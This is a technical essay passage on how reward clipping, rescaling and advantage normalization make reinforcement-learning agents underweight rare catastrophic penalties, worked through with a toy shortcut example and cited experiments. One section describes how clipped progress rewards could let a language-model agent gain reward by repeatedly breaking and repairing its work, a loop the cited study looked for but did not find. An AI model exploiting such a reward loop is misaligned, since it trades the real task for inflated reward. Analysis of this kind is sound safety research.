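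On this problem, the Huber loss on expected errors gave only slightly more accurate values than the squared loss. That accuracy is averaged over states, and the problem doesn't test whether an agent learns to avoid a penalty, because the agent has no actions to choose between. The result also doesn't show how well DQN's version would do, because both losses here are applied to the expected error, while DQN clips each sampled error. If the start state had its own estimate, clipping sampled errors at 1 would make the penalty lower that estimate by about 0.01, when it should lower it by about 10.

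### Agents that learn a distribution of returns

Some descendants of DQN estimate the whole distribution of possible returns instead of a single average. Patterson and colleagues note that these methods can learn statistics other than the expected return, but that the ways they store a distribution impose limits. Such an agent may therefore not represent a rare disaster as a small spike far from the other returns.

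C51 assigns probabilities to 51 evenly spaced returns within a range fixed before training, and it moves any return outside the range to the nearest end. With a range from −10 to 10, the penalty becomes −10 and the shortcut's average return is +0.9989. A range of ±100,000 would include the penalty, but the 51 values would be 4,000 apart. The agent would then have to represent the difference between returns of 0 and +1 by moving 0.025% of the probability from one value to the next.

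QR-DQN has no fixed range of returns. It divides the return distribution into slices of equal probability and estimates the return at each slice's midpoint. With 200 slices, the lowest midpoint is at a probability of 1 in 400. The penalty occurs in only 1 in 10,000 shortcuts, so under plain quantile regression all 200 estimates settle at +1, and the agent ignores the penalty. If the penalty came slightly more often than 1 in 400, the lowest estimate would drop to −100,000 and pull the average down to about −499, twice the true average of about −249.

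The table compares these methods on the shortcut case. The last column gives the penalty probability above which the agent would switch to the safe action.

| Method | Learned value of the shortcut | Effective penalty | Switches to the safe action above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | −9.0 | 100,000 | 1 in 100,001 |
| Rewards clipped to ±1 | +0.9998 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| Errors clipped to ±1 | +0.9999 | 0.0001 | 1 in 2 |
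| C51, range −10 to 10 | +0.9989 | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| QR-DQN, 200 slices | +1 | none | 1 in 400 |

All these values assume unlimited data, so collecting more would not change the last four rows.

### Capped rewards in recent experiments

People still cap rewards well beyond Atari, and experiments from 2026 show both why they do it and what can go wrong.

The clearest benefit appears in robot control. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, used PPO to train simulated robots to reach a target position and stay there. Designers usually add a penalty proportional to squared speed in such tasks, and a few fast movements can make that penalty enormous. Zhang and colleagues capped the squared speed at 4 on two robots, a two-link pendulum called Pendubot and a seven-joint arm called Franka. At a penalty weight of 1,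 this was the difference between failure and success:

| Robot | Speed penalty | Longest stay at the target (seconds) | Average return target | Critic's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendubot | none | 6.87 | 31.9 | 320 |
| Pendubot | uncapped | 0.018 | −928 | 26,500,000 |
| Pendubot | capped | 5.72 | −245 | 1,040 |
| Franka | none | 14.58 | 94.5 | 0.495 |
| Franka | uncapped | 0.008 | −819 | 1,090 |
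| Franka | capped | 9.46 | −99.2 | 149 |

These figures come from one random seed per setting, though Zhang and colleagues saw the same recovery in performance over five seeds. Capping the reward shrinks the critic's targets as well as its errors, so a smaller error doesn't necessarily mean a better critic. On Pendubot, the typical error (the square root of the figure in the table) fell from 5.5 times the average return target to about 13% of it, so the critic did improve. On Franka, it rose from 4% of the average target to 12%, which suggests that most of the drop in raw error there came from smaller targets.

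The rows without a speed penalty are more relevant to rare disasters. Both robots did best without the penalty, because a robot that moves too fast overshoots the target and loses reward anyway. The cap was therefore safe here, but it would not be in the shortcut case, where nothing else in the reward discourages the agent from taking the shortcut.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In *LongR*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about long documents and rewarded them for quoting useful passages. A second model scores each passage by how much easier the passage is to predict with the question and document than without them. The score can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so a bad quotation can occasionally produce an extreme negative reward. Setting a minimum score of −1 raised the 8-billion-parameter model's result on a long-document benchmark from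 36.23 to 36.98.

I would not read much into that gain of 0.75. When Yu and colleagues tested the model trained without the floor, using three different seeds for generating answers, its results ranged from 35.79 to 37.77, a much larger difference. At most, the experiment suggests that the floor did no harm. The extreme scores it removed came from the formula rather than from disasters the model was supposed to avoid.

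Clipping can also create a reward the designer never intended. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward language-model agents for progress on tasks in which some requirements depend on others. They compute a progress score between 0 and 1 after each step and use the change in that score as the reward. Without clipping, the changes add up to the final score, so an agent gains nothing by undoing and redoing its work.

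Most of their runs clip each change to between −0.3 and 0.3, which breaks this property. Take a task with three requirements, each dependent on the one before, and an agent that has met all three. It breaks the first requirement, repairs the fault and then meets the requirement again. The progress scores below follow from the formula that Chen and colleagues use:

| Step | Progress score | True change | Clipped reward |
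|---|---|---|---|
| Break the first requirement | 1 → 0.17 | −0.83 | −0.3 |
| Repair the fault | 0.17 → 0.67 | +0.50 | +0.3 |
| Meet the requirement again | 0.67 → 1 | +0.33 | +0.3 |
| Total | | 0 | +0.3 |

The loss comes in one large step and the recovery in two smaller ones, so clipping reduces the loss by more than it reduces the recovery. This is another case of the objection that clipping makes an agent optimize how often rewards occur rather than their sum, and here an agent could exploit it by repeating the loop.

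Chen and colleagues looked for agents learning to break things and then repair them for reward, but did not find this. Across three training runs on simulated household tasks, between 1.2% and 1.5% of the 57,600 recorded attempts contained a break followed by a repair. The share did not keep rising during training. On average, clipping slightly reduced the total reward per attempt, because it cut more from gains than from losses. These agents rarely broke things, and an agent has to do so often before it can learn that this raises its reward.

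The clip did more visible harm on a simulated shopping site. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the 0.3 limit completed 63.0% of its purchases correctly, against 67.7% for one trained without it. A baseline with no progress rewards reached 65.9%, so adding progress rewards with the limit in place lowered the success rate. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the limit shrinking the large changes in progress score that occur when the model opens or abandons a product. They chose between these versions using the same 256 tasks on which they report results, so the exact gap is uncertain. In their stored records, the limit affected at most about 5% of steps in any of the three kinds of task they checked, but it can still matter because those steps have the largest consequences.

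They also wrote a version that carries the clipped remainder forward to later steps, so that the total reward is correct if the episode is long enough, but they did not use it in any reported run. It would do little for a penalty of 100,000, because at a limit of −1 per step the agent would need 100,000 steps to receive the whole penalty, and in the shortcut case the episode ends as soon as the penalty arrives.

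## Rescaling rewards and value targets instead of clipping them

Several methods avoid clipping by dividing rewards or returns by a measure of their size, or by compressing large values smoothly so that they remain distinct.

Subtracting one constant from every reward and dividing by another preserves a rare penalty's expected weight, because the average of the rescaled rewards is the rescaled average. But applying a clip, square root or logarithm to each sample before averaging gives a rare, large number too little weight, as DQN does when it clips each TD error.

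### Pop-Art

Pop-Art, the method that van Hasselt and colleagues proposed in place of reward clipping, keeps running averages of each learning target Y and of its square:

μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ² = ν − μ²

The averaging rate β sets how quickly the influence of old targets decays. The network learns to predict the normalized target (Y − μ)/σ, and multiplying its output by σ and adding μ converts the prediction back to the original units.

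On its own, this would cause a new problem. Every change to μ or σ would shift the value estimates of all states, including those that were already right. Pop-Art prevents this by correcting the network's last layer, which is linear, with weights w and bias b:

w ← (σ_old / σ_new) w

b ← (σ_old b + μ_old − μ_new) / σ_new

The correction leaves every value estimate unchanged in the original units. Pop-Art stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

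Suppose β is 1 in 10,000 and the agent in the shortcut case has seen only safe actions and ordinary shortcuts, in equal numbers, so that μ and σ are both 0.5. The first penalty then lowers the running mean to −9.5 and raises the scale to about 1,000, so the normalized penalty is about −100.

A larger penalty would also give about −100. The difference between the target and the new mean is (1 − β) times its difference D from the old mean, and the new variance is at least β(1 − β)D². Dividing one by the square root of the other gives the bound that van Hasselt and colleagues prove:

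|Y − μ| / σ ≤ √((1 − β)/β)

At β = 1 in 10,000 the right-hand side is just under 100, whatever the targets are.

This bound differs from a clip at 100 because Pop-Art also shrinks the ordinary rewards, which a clip would leave unchanged. Rewards of 0 and +1 were 2 apart in normalized units before the penalty and are 0.001 apart after it.

The learned mean stays correct, which is easiest to see by following the bias b. With learning rate α, a target changes b by α times the normalized error. Multiplying by σ converts that into a change in the value estimate, and σ cancels:

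change in estimate = α(Y − estimate)

This is the ordinary update with no normalization, so the estimate settles around −9.0 and the effective penalty is the full 100,000. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove more generally that training with Pop-Art gives the same results as training on raw targets with the updates to the layers below the last one divided by σ².

Pop-Art therefore protects the hidden layers, which many states share, from large targets. Without it, updates to these layers grow with the square of the targets' size, so at a scale of 1,000 Pop-Art makes them a million times smaller. The shortcut's value estimate is still as noisy as it would be without normalization.

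The hidden layers give the penalty less than its full weight. Pop-Art raises the scale before it applies the penalty's update, but it normalizes ordinary rewards by a small scale during long stretches without penalties. The last layer can still learn the right average if the features it receives distinguish the shortcut from other actions.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested Pop-Art with rare large targets on a small supervised problem. A network read binary numbers from 0 to 1,023 and had to output their values, but every thousandth example had a target of 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed a small learning rate to remain stable on these examples, and it barely improved on the others between them. Pop-Art could use a learning rate ten times as high and had much lower errors. Its best averaging rate was about 0.32, which keeps normalized targets between -1.5 and 1.5. However, the input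 always indicated when the target would be large, unlike in the shortcut case.

### Atari without clipping

In their main experiment, van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on 57 Atari games. They compared the usual version, which clips rewards and TD errors, with one that used Pop-Art and clipped neither. They also measured gradients in a third version without clipping or Pop-Art. For each game, they took the median gradient size over training. Across 95% of games, these medians spanned more than six orders of magnitude with neither method, almost four with clipping and less than two with Pop-Art.

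The effect on scores was much less uniform. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where a random player scores 0% and a human 100%, its median advantage over clipping was 0.4 percentage points and its mean advantage was 34 points. Scores improved greatly on Centipede and Gopher, and in Ms. Pac-Man the agent learned to hunt ghosts.

Scores in Video Pinball and Star Gunner got substantially worse. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot a mothership to reach the next level, which earns many points at once, while the agent trained on clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that both agents looked only a dozen or so seconds ahead. Restoring the true rewards can therefore lower the score if the agent doesn't look far enough ahead.

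The case for Pop-Art is stronger when one network has to learn many games. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a single agent on all 57 games, with a separate mean and scale for each. They added Pop-Art to IMPALA, a system in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner. The median scores, from games that began with random starts, were:

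| Agent | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without clipping or Pop-Art, the agent learned nothing on at least half the games. *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets* (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018) attributes this to the large differences in reward scale between games. Pop-Art also gives each game its own value output, so Hessel and colleagues tested an agent with separate outputs but no normalization. It did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the rescaling probably caused the gain.

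These results concern differences between games, but a rare penalty creates a difference within a single game. Hessel and colleagues also divide the policy gradient by σ. They update the network before the statistics, so the divisor does not depend on whether the current shortcut ended in a penalty, and the average policy gradient keeps its direction. But with this order the bound no longer covers the first penalty, which would become −200,000 when divided by a scale of 0.5.

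They mention the opposite order as an option they did not need. That order would restore the bound, but the algorithm would divide each penalty by a scale that the penalty had just raised. It would divide ordinary rewards from a quiet stretch by a much smaller scale, so the policy gradient would understate the penalty.

### Small rewards after a large one

Once a penalty has raised the scale σ, ordinary rewards have little influence on the hidden layers. With β = 1/10,000, σ takes about 14,000 more targets to halve. In the shortcut case a new penalty arrives about every 20,000 episodes, so σ rarely has time to return to its old level.

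Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, showed the same effect with large gains in a game they built called Ponglantis. It starts as Pong, with rewards of ±1, and switches to Atlantis after the agent scores 10 points. Rewards in Atlantis are about 1,000 times larger. The Pop-Art agent made no meaningful progress beyond the Pong phase. Dann and Thangarajah think the first Atlantis rewards raised the scale so far that the agent could hardly learn from Pong any more. A huge penalty can therefore slow the learning of everything else, even when the penalty's own average is right.

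Spectral DQN splits each reward into components that all lie between −1 and 1. In base 2, the components stand for successive amounts of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A reward of +1 fills the first component. A reward of −100,000 fills the first sixteen components and 53% of the seventeenth, all with a negative sign. The agent learns the average of each component separately, then adds the averages, using those amounts as weights.

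For the shortcut this sum is −9.0, so it preserves the expected penalty. Each component is an average of small numbers, which avoids huge errors, but the estimates must be very precise. The seventeenth component has a weight of 65,536, so an error of 0.0001 in its average changes the shortcut's value by about 6.6.

### A running standard deviation with a clip at 10

The PPO reward wrapper for robotics tasks divides rewards by a running standard deviation, then clips them at ±10. The clipping changes the agent's preferences, but the division alone would not, because it scales all rewards by the same factor once the running estimate has settled.

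In the shortcut case each episode has one reward, so the discounted sum that the wrapper tracks equals that reward. If the agent takes the shortcut half the time, the standard deviation of this sum is about 707. Dividing by it turns an ordinary +1 into 0.0014 and the penalty into −141, which the wrapper then clips to −10. The effective penalty is therefore about 7,070 times the ordinary reward. A fixed clip at −10 would make it only 10 times, but 7,070 is still below the break-even point of 9,999, so the average update favours the shortcut.

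The clip affects any penalty that is rare enough, however large it is. If a penalty of size M occurs in a fraction P of episodes and dominates the variance, the standard deviation is about M√P. Dividing M by this gives 1/√P, which exceeds the clip limit of 10 when P is below 1 in 100. Clipping then leaves a fraction 10√P of the penalty, or 7% in the shortcut case, where P is 1 in 20,000.

A larger M helps here, unlike with a fixed clip, because it also shrinks the ordinary rewards. Doubling the penalty to 200,000 doubles the effective penalty to about 14,100, and the agent then learns to avoid the shortcut. Raising the clip from 10 to 15 would also be barely enough. But neither change is dependable, because the scale depends on how often the agent takes the shortcut. If it does so only 1% of the time, the standard deviation falls to about 100 and the effective penalty to about 1,000. If it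 always does so, the effective penalty is almost exactly at break-even. An agent that starts out cautious therefore has a stronger incentive to take the shortcut than one that already takes it often.

The problem is worse at the start of training. Until the first penalty, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the wrapper turns each +1 into +2. The first penalty, clipped to −10, then counts for only five of the ordinary rewards before it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, criticize scaling by standard deviation for a related reason. When rewards are sparse, the standard deviation can be close to zero, and dividing by it enlarges every reward drastically. In the extreme case of an agent that had only ever taken ordinary shortcuts, rewards would never vary, and the wrapper could inflate each +1 to the cap of +10, as large as the clipped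 penalty.

In longer episodes, a penalty can stay in the running sum for many steps while the discount shrinks it, which raises the standard deviation. With a discount of 0.99 and penalties scattered through very long episodes, the clip would affect only penalties rarer than about 1 in 5,000 steps. If the penalty ends the episode and the code then resets the sum, the threshold is about 1 in 100 steps again.

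### Square roots and logarithms

Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, compress the action value instead of the reward. Their agent learns values transformed by

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz

with ε = 0.01. To compute a target, the agent converts the next state's value back to original units, adds the reward and applies h to the total. The square root makes large values much smaller but, unlike a clip, never makes two different values equal. The agent can therefore still tell that knocking down ten pins in Bowling is better than knocking down one.

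Pohlen and colleagues prove that the transform h leaves the best policy unchanged when the environment is deterministic. Each action then has only one outcome, so there is nothing to average, and h preserves the order of the values. When outcomes are random, the agent averages the transformed targets. They warn in their appendix that the learned values may then differ from the transformed true values.

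The table shows how much they differ for the shortcut. It includes the same square root without the εz term, and symlog, a logarithmic transform defined as sign(x) ln(|x| + 1). The agent learns each average by minimizing squared error, then converts it back to the original units.

| Transform | +1 becomes | −100,000 becomes | Average | Learned value | Effective penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
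| Square root, ε = 0.01 | 0.424 | −1,315 | +0.293 | +0.65 | 3,500 |
| Square root, ε = 0 | 0.414 | −315 | +0.383 | +0.91 | 880 |
| Symlog | 0.693 | −11.5 | +0.692 | +0.998 | 23 |

The safe action has a value of 0 under all three, so the agent prefers the shortcut every time. Pohlen and colleagues added the small εz term to keep the inverse of h from becoming too steep, but it also contributes most of the transformed penalty, 1,000 of the 1,315 in the first row. Because this term grows in proportion to M, raising M to about 364,000 would make the agent avoid the shortcut, whereas with symlog M would need more than 3,000 digits.

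Pohlen and colleagues' agent would do worse than the first row because it uses a Huber loss with a threshold of 1 on the transformed errors. The penalty's error of more than 1,300 therefore has no more influence than an error of 1, so the learned value is about +0.9997 and the effective penalty is about 2.

Even the guarantee that learning converges is weak when outcomes are random. The proof requires a discount below about 0.02, which is 1 divided by the product of the upper bounds on the slopes of h (0.51) and its inverse (100). The agent used 0.999, and Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge that this is outside the proven range.

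The full agent, which used the transform and also learned from human demonstrations, beat an average human on 40 of 42 Atari games. In tests on six games, removing the transform left training stable but made scores significantly worse. Replacing it with Pop-Art also made scores significantly worse overall. Pohlen and colleagues suggest this happened because the demonstrations put large rewards into the very first batches, before Pop-Art's statistics had adapted. According to Dann and Thangarajah, the transform has since become the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari, including in R2D2 and Agent57.

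Atari is a favourable setting for the transform, though, because the games contain little randomness. Van Hasselt and colleagues had to add random delays at the start and occasional random actions during evaluation to make one game differ from the next. The transform's success on Atari is therefore weak evidence of how it handles an action whose result is nearly always good and occasionally disastrous.

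### DreamerV3's averages in original units

Hafner and colleagues' agent, DreamerV3, also compresses large numbers logarithmically, but it takes averages in the original units. It learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined sequences of states, actions and rewards. It uses symlog with a squared error for observations, but a different method for rewards and returns because they can be random.

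The network assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values, called bins, which are close together near zero and exponentially further apart away from it. The outermost bins are at about ±485 million. The prediction is the probability-weighted average of the bin values. A target that falls between two bins is represented by weights on both, chosen so that their weighted average equals the target.

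Suppose for simplicity that the bins are at the values whose symlog is a whole number. The −100,000 then lies between the bins at −59,873 and −162,754, which receive 61% and 39% of its weight. Their weighted average is −100,000. If the network learns the right probabilities for the shortcut, its prediction is −9.0 and the effective penalty is the full 100,000.

The training signal for each example depends only on the probabilities, so a target of −100,000 produces no larger a gradient than a target of −10 if the network assigned both the same probability. The bin values still preserve the size of the penalty. The network must still learn the penalty's probability accurately, because an error of 0.0001 in the probability of the −100,000 bin shifts the predicted value by 10.

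A simpler version, which trains the critic to predict the symlog of the return with a squared error, loses this advantage. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) applies these techniques to PPO and includes this version as an option. The critic averages returns after the transform, so it would value the shortcut at +0.998, as in the last row of the table. This incorrect value would bias the policy only in longer tasks, where the critic's prediction partly replaces the actual outcome.

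DreamerV3 rescales the policy's learning signal separately. It measures the range S between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in a batch, smooths S over time and divides the advantages by the larger of S and 1. Hafner and colleagues chose percentiles so that a few extreme returns would not shrink all the others. The minimum of 1 prevents the agent from magnifying noise when rewards are small or rare.

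With sampled rewards from the shortcut case, the returns in a batch have a 5th percentile of 0 and a 95th percentile of +1, because only 1 in 20,000 returns is the penalty. S is then 1, so the penalty would enter the policy gradient at full size, with all its noise. But DreamerV3 trains on imagined rewards. If its reward model predicts the average of −9.0 for the shortcut, the returns are 0 and −9.0, and S is 9. Dividing by S turns the advantages of +4.5 and −4.5 into +0.5 and −0.5, and the gradient from every batch points away from the shortcut.

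Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. They also removed its techniques one at a time on 14 tasks and found that return scaling and the exponentially spaced bins were among the most important. The results support using both for rewards of very different sizes, but they do not show how accurately the reward model would learn a probability of 1 in 10,000.

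### Thresholds that grow with the data

Clipping does lasting harm only if the threshold stays fixed. Statisticians who study heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution, raise the threshold as they collect more observations. *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) applies this method to bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. The shortcut case is a bandit with two actions.

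One of its estimators averages the rewards from an action but replaces any that are too large with 0. If u is an upper limit on the average squared reward, and δ is the accepted chance of failure, the largest reward that the estimator keeps at observation t is

√(u t / ln(1/δ))

For the shortcut, the average squared reward is about pM², or 1 million. Setting the threshold equal to M and solving for t cancels M:

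t = ln(1/δ) / p

The threshold therefore reaches the penalty after about 1/p observations, multiplied by a factor that depends on the required confidence. With δ at 5%, that factor is 3 and the threshold reaches 100,000 after about 30,000 shortcuts. The estimator counts any penalty before that point as 0 and any later one in full. Its expected estimate turns negative at about 33,000 shortcuts and converges to −9.0 with unlimited data, which no fixed clip below 9,999 can achieve.

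The delay costs less than it seems to, because data sets much smaller than 1/p usually contain no penalty anyway. But a growing threshold does not make rare events easy to learn either. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) gives a limit on the estimator's error in both directions:

error ≤ 4√(u ln(1/δ) / n)

To guarantee an error below 9, and so a negative estimate for the shortcut, n has to be about 590,000.

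The truncated average improves on a plain average when the algorithm needs high confidence. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021) notes that the error limit for a plain average grows much faster as the allowed chance of failure, δ, shrinks, roughly as 1/√δ when only the variance is known to be finite. When δ is one in a million, this factor is 1,000, compared with 3.7 for the truncated average. With limits this wide, an algorithm that tries any option that might still be good ends up choosing at random.

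The same work describes another robust estimate, which divides the data into blocks and takes the median of the block averages. With blocks of 1,000, the estimate for the shortcut would be +1, since 90% of the blocks contain no penalty. The median block contains a penalty only when blocks are longer than about 7,000, so this method also needs close to 1/p observations.

Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, extend the idea to problems with many states, where values are linear functions of known features. Like DQN's error clipping, their method in effect uses a Huber loss, but it raises the threshold as observations accumulate. For one action with constant noise, the threshold is proportional to the noise level times the square root of the number of observations. With noise of 1,000, it reaches 100,000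 after about 10,000 shortcuts, ignoring a constant factor.

Huang and colleagues object to truncated averages because their error limits depend on the size of the rewards rather than on how much the rewards vary. An action that always gave −100,000 would have no noise, yet the error limit above would be extremely large. The limits that Huang and colleagues propose depend on variation around the average.

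All these formulas require some knowledge of the tail. A designer knows M but may not know p, and estimating u from early data would fail badly because the shortcut's average squared reward is 1 until the first penalty. With u = 1 and δ at 5%, the threshold would take about 30 billion shortcuts to reach 100,000.

Methods that set the threshold from the data don't need u fixed in advance, but they still have difficulty with rare penalties. *$(\epsilon, u)$-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2023) assumes that the part of the distribution beyond the threshold does not have a positive average. The shortcut satisfies this assumption, but cutting off its penalty can only make the estimate too high. That is acceptable for an algorithm that deliberately tries actions whose value it may be overestimating, since it keeps collecting data on them, but it is dangerous if each trial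 can end in disaster.

*Visible Tails* (2026) analyses discarding a fixed number of the largest observations. One of the failure probabilities in its proof is e^(−k/6), where k is the number discarded, so keeping this probability below 5% requires discarding at least 18. In the shortcut case, the average would exclude the first 18 penalties, and the agent would take about 180,000 shortcuts to collect that many.

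## Normalizing advantages within a batch

If no wrapper has clipped or compressed the reward, the −100,000 penalty reaches the advantage at full size. Most PPO code then rescales the advantages across the whole batch before computing the policy gradient. In the shortcut case, this step reverses the direction of the average update, even though it clips nothing and discards no samples.

### What the code computes

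For n advantages A₁, …, Aₙ with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the code replaces each one with

Âᵢ = (Aᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The n advantages can come from the whole batch or, as in the official PPO code, from one minibatch. ICLR Blog Track notes that libraries such as Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL follow that code closely. The choice makes a large difference to n. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, a large study of such implementation choices, used default settings that collect 2,048 steps and split them into minibatches of 64. Normalizing each minibatch then means computing 32 separate means and standard deviations in every pass through the data.

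Normalizing advantages within a batch is meant to control the size of the update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that very large advantages can make updates too aggressive and tiny ones can make them vanish. It also warns that normalization changes the exact direction of the gradient, and that the mean and standard deviation of a small minibatch are noisy.

If the samples in a batch are independent, subtracting the mean advantage only multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of samples, so the effect is negligible in large batches. The factor comes from each sample's own advantage, which makes up 1/n of the mean. The other samples' advantages have no effect on average, because the product of one sample's advantage and another sample's gradient of the log-probability has an expected value of zero.

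Individual advantages can still change sign. With an exact critic, a safe action in the shortcut case has an advantage of +4.5 and an ordinary shortcut has +5.5. In a batch with no penalty the mean is about 5, so subtracting it makes the safe action's advantage negative, although that action is the better choice. *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies* (2026) proposes preserving every sign and rescaling the positive and negative advantages so that both groups have the same average size. That would not help with a rare penalty, because a lone penalty would be the entire negative group and the method would shrink it to the size of an average positive advantage.

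### The largest possible normalized advantage

However large a penalty is, its normalized advantage cannot exceed √(n − 1) in size. The proof needs two facts, which *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) states for its own version of normalization. With ε ignored, normalized advantages always add up to zero, and the average of their squares is always one:

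Â₁ + Â₂ + … + Âₙ = 0

Â₁² + Â₂² + … + Âₙ² = n

Let x be any one of them. The other n − 1 must add up to −x. Numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest possible sum of squares when they are all equal, so the squares of the others add up to at least x²/(n − 1). Therefore

x² + x²/(n − 1) ≤ n

The left side equals x² · n/(n − 1), which gives

|x| ≤ √(n − 1)

The bound is 1 for two samples, about 7.9 for 64 and about 45 for 2,048. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* shows that with two samples, unequal advantages always become +1 and −1, however far apart they are. The formula matches the Pop-Art bound from the previous section when the averaging rate is 1/n.

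A normalized value reaches the bound only if all the others are equal, and a growing outlier pushes the batch towards that state. In *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove that as one reward moves further from the rest, its normalized value tends to √(n − 1) in size, and every other value tends to 1/√(n − 1) with the opposite sign (Proposition 2.1). The normalized difference between any two of the others is their original difference divided by σ, so it shrinks to zero as σ grows.

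How large a penalty has to be for this to happen depends on the spread of the other samples. If they have a standard deviation of s, and the penalty lies a distance D below their mean, the normalized penalty is exactly

−√(n − 1) × D / √(D² + ns²)

When D equals s√n, the penalty contributes as much to the variance as all the other samples combined, and its normalized size is 71% of the bound. As a rule of thumb, the size of a penalty stops mattering once it is well above s√n. Ordinary rewards in the shortcut case have a spread s of 0.5, so s√n is about 23 for a batch of 2,048 and 4 for a minibatch of 64.

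The table shows the formula's results for a batch of 2,048 episodes with one penalty and equal numbers of the two actions. The third column gives the difference in normalized advantage between an ordinary shortcut and a safe action.

| Penalty size M | Normalized penalty | Ordinary shortcut minus safe action | Gradient of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | | 2.0 | +0.50 |
| 10 | −19.0 | 1.8 | +0.45 |
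| 100 | −44.1 | 0.44 | +0.099 |
| 1,000 | −45.2 | 0.045 | +0.0003 |
| 10,000 | −45.2 | 0.0045 | −0.0099 |
| 100,000 | −45.2 | 0.00045 | −0.0109 |
| 10,000,000 | −45.2 | 0.0000045 | −0.0111 |

The normalized penalty barely changes between M = 100 and M = 10,000,000. The gradient changes over the first part of that range, mostly because the contribution of the ordinary rewards shrinks toward zero. Once that contribution is negligible, a single penalty gives a gradient of about −0.011, and a larger penalty does not increase its magnitude.

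### When the average gradient changes sign

Each row of the table describes one kind of batch. The policy learns from a mixture of these batches, about nine in ten of which contain no penalty.

Without a penalty, half the rewards are 0 and half are +1. Normalization turns them into −1 and +1, and the gradient is +0.5, towards the shortcut. One penalty of 100,000 raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to about 2,209, and dividing by it shrinks the gradient from −24.2 to −0.011. This gradient correctly points away from the shortcut, but it is only about a forty-sixth as large as the gradient from a batch without a penalty.

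Averaged over all batches, the normalized gradient is

0.903 × 0.5 − 0.097 × 0.011 ≈ +0.45

The true gradient is −2.25. Plain REINFORCE gives very noisy estimates of it, but their average is correct. With normalization, the average estimate moves the policy towards the shortcut.

The reversal happens because the divisor and the gradient both depend on whether the batch contains a penalty. The divisor is large when it does, which shrinks the large negative gradient, and small when it doesn't, which enlarges the small positive one. Using more batches of the same size would not remove the reversal, because the average would converge to +0.45.

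At the learning rate of 0.1 from the earlier example, nine batches without a penalty raise the probability of the shortcut from 50% to about 61%. Without normalization, a penalty in the tenth batch cut that probability to 13%, but normalization reduces the drop to less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Splitting the batch into minibatches makes this worse. If a batch with one penalty is split into 32 minibatches, 31 of them contain no penalty, and each of those has a gradient of +0.5 towards the shortcut. The remaining minibatch has a gradient of −0.063. The average is +0.48, so the agent moves towards the shortcut even during a pass over data that contains the penalty.

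The next table compares these cases with no normalization and with a fixed divisor of 707, the long-run standard deviation of the rewards. All figures are gradients at θ = 0.

| Divisor | Batch without a penalty | Batch with one penalty | Average over all batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.25 | −24.2 | −2.25 |
| Standard deviation of each minibatch of 64 | +0.50 | +0.48 | +0.50 |
| Standard deviation of the whole batch | +0.50 | −0.011 | +0.45 |
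| Fixed at 707 | +0.00035 | −0.034 | −0.0032 |

Summing the contributions of penalties and ordinary rewards separately over all batches gives an effective penalty of about 24 for whole-batch normalization and about 4 for minibatches of 64. Both values are close to the rule-of-thumb thresholds and far below the 9,999 needed to make the agent avoid the shortcut. Raising M further does not change them.

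Starting from a more cautious policy doesn't help either. The average update makes the shortcut more likely whatever its starting probability, so an agent that rarely takes the shortcut at first tends to take it more often as training goes on.

Normalization can push the agent in the wrong direction even when the penalty is not very rare. Suppose a penalty of 1,000 comes once in 100 shortcuts, so the expected penalty per shortcut is still 10. A batch of 2,048 then contains about ten penalties, and normalizing over the whole batch gives an average gradient of −0.031, which correctly moves the agent away from the shortcut. If the same data is normalized in minibatches of 64, 73% of them contain no penalty, and the average gradient is +0.34, which moves the agent toward the shortcut.

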